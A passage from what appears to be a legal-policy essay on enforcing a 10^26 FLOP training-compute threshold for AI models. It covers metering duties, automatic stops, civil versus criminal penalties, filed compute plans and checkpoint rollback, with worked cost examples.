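A more serious objection is that the rule may discourage developers from counting their compute. A developer that knows it has crossed the threshold must stop, report and seal the weights, so it may prefer not to know. The provision about careful developers is meant to deal with this, but it leaves prosecutors arguing about what a careful developer would have done with records that the accused never made.

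A duty to meter would work better. The developer would have to keep a running total of the compute used for every model above, say, 5×10^25 FLOP, and set the job to stop before 10^26. An inspector could check for the total and the automatic stop without proving that any model had crossed. The penalty for failing to meter would have to be comparable with the penalty for continuing after a crossing. A fine of $100,000 would be less than 0.1% of the cost of the 60-day run, so a developer could choose to pay it to avoid knowing whether the run had crossed. British law avoids this problem with drivers, since refusing to give a breath sample at a police station can bring much the same penalty as failing the test.

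With that duty in place, the careful-developer provision would matter less, and legislators could answer Ziff's objection by limiting the serious offence to cases of actual knowledge. Carelessness could remain a lesser offence, as in Florida, or bring only a civil penalty, as in the split rule.

### Could a developer price in the civil penalty?

Under the split rule, a developer that planned to cross the threshold and pay the civil fine would commit a crime by running the next training step, because it would know of the crossing as it happened. The usual complaint about civil fines, that a rich company treats them as a cost of doing business, would apply only to a company willing to risk a crossing it did not intend.

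That risk can be worth taking. Suppose the developer's count has a 5% error and the developer is deciding whether to stop at 9×10^25 or 9.5×10^25 FLOP. The additional training takes a little over three days, costs $8 million in chip time, and raises the chance of being over the threshold from about 1% to about 15%. If the civil fine is $10 million, the added risk costs the developer about $1.3 million on average, so it will train for the extra days if they are worth what the chips cost. The fine would have to be about $60 million to change that decision, even if the authority discovered every crossing. A developer that had left a sensible margin and been unlucky would have to pay the same larger fine.

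Requiring a developer to go back to just below 10^26 does not solve the problem on its own, because a company that aimed for the threshold would lose only the excess. The law could instead require a company to file its planned compute before training, or again before an extension, and to return to the last checkpoint within that plan if it crosses the threshold by accident. The 50,000-chip developer would then go back to its day-60 checkpoint and lose the whole ten-day extension, or $24 million of chip time, instead of the four days it would lose by returning to day 66.

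Developers would have an incentive to file plans close to 10^26, so the authority would need to refuse any plan that leaves no margin for the developer's own counting error. A developer whose finished model went over because an authority changed the counting rule should instead apply for a licence, as suggested earlier.

Heim and Koessler's view of thresholds also supports civil correction. They accept that regulators may base precautionary measures on compute alone, provided regulators can remove the measures if they prove unnecessary. A conviction is harder to undo than a seal, which an authority can lift after testing the model.

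The split rule's remaining weakness is that prosecutors must prove actual knowledge, and the evidence is on the developer's servers. The duty to meter would produce much of that evidence. If the alarm went off on day 66 and somebody raised the limit to let the job continue, the log would show when the company knew it was about to cross the threshold and which account changed the setting.
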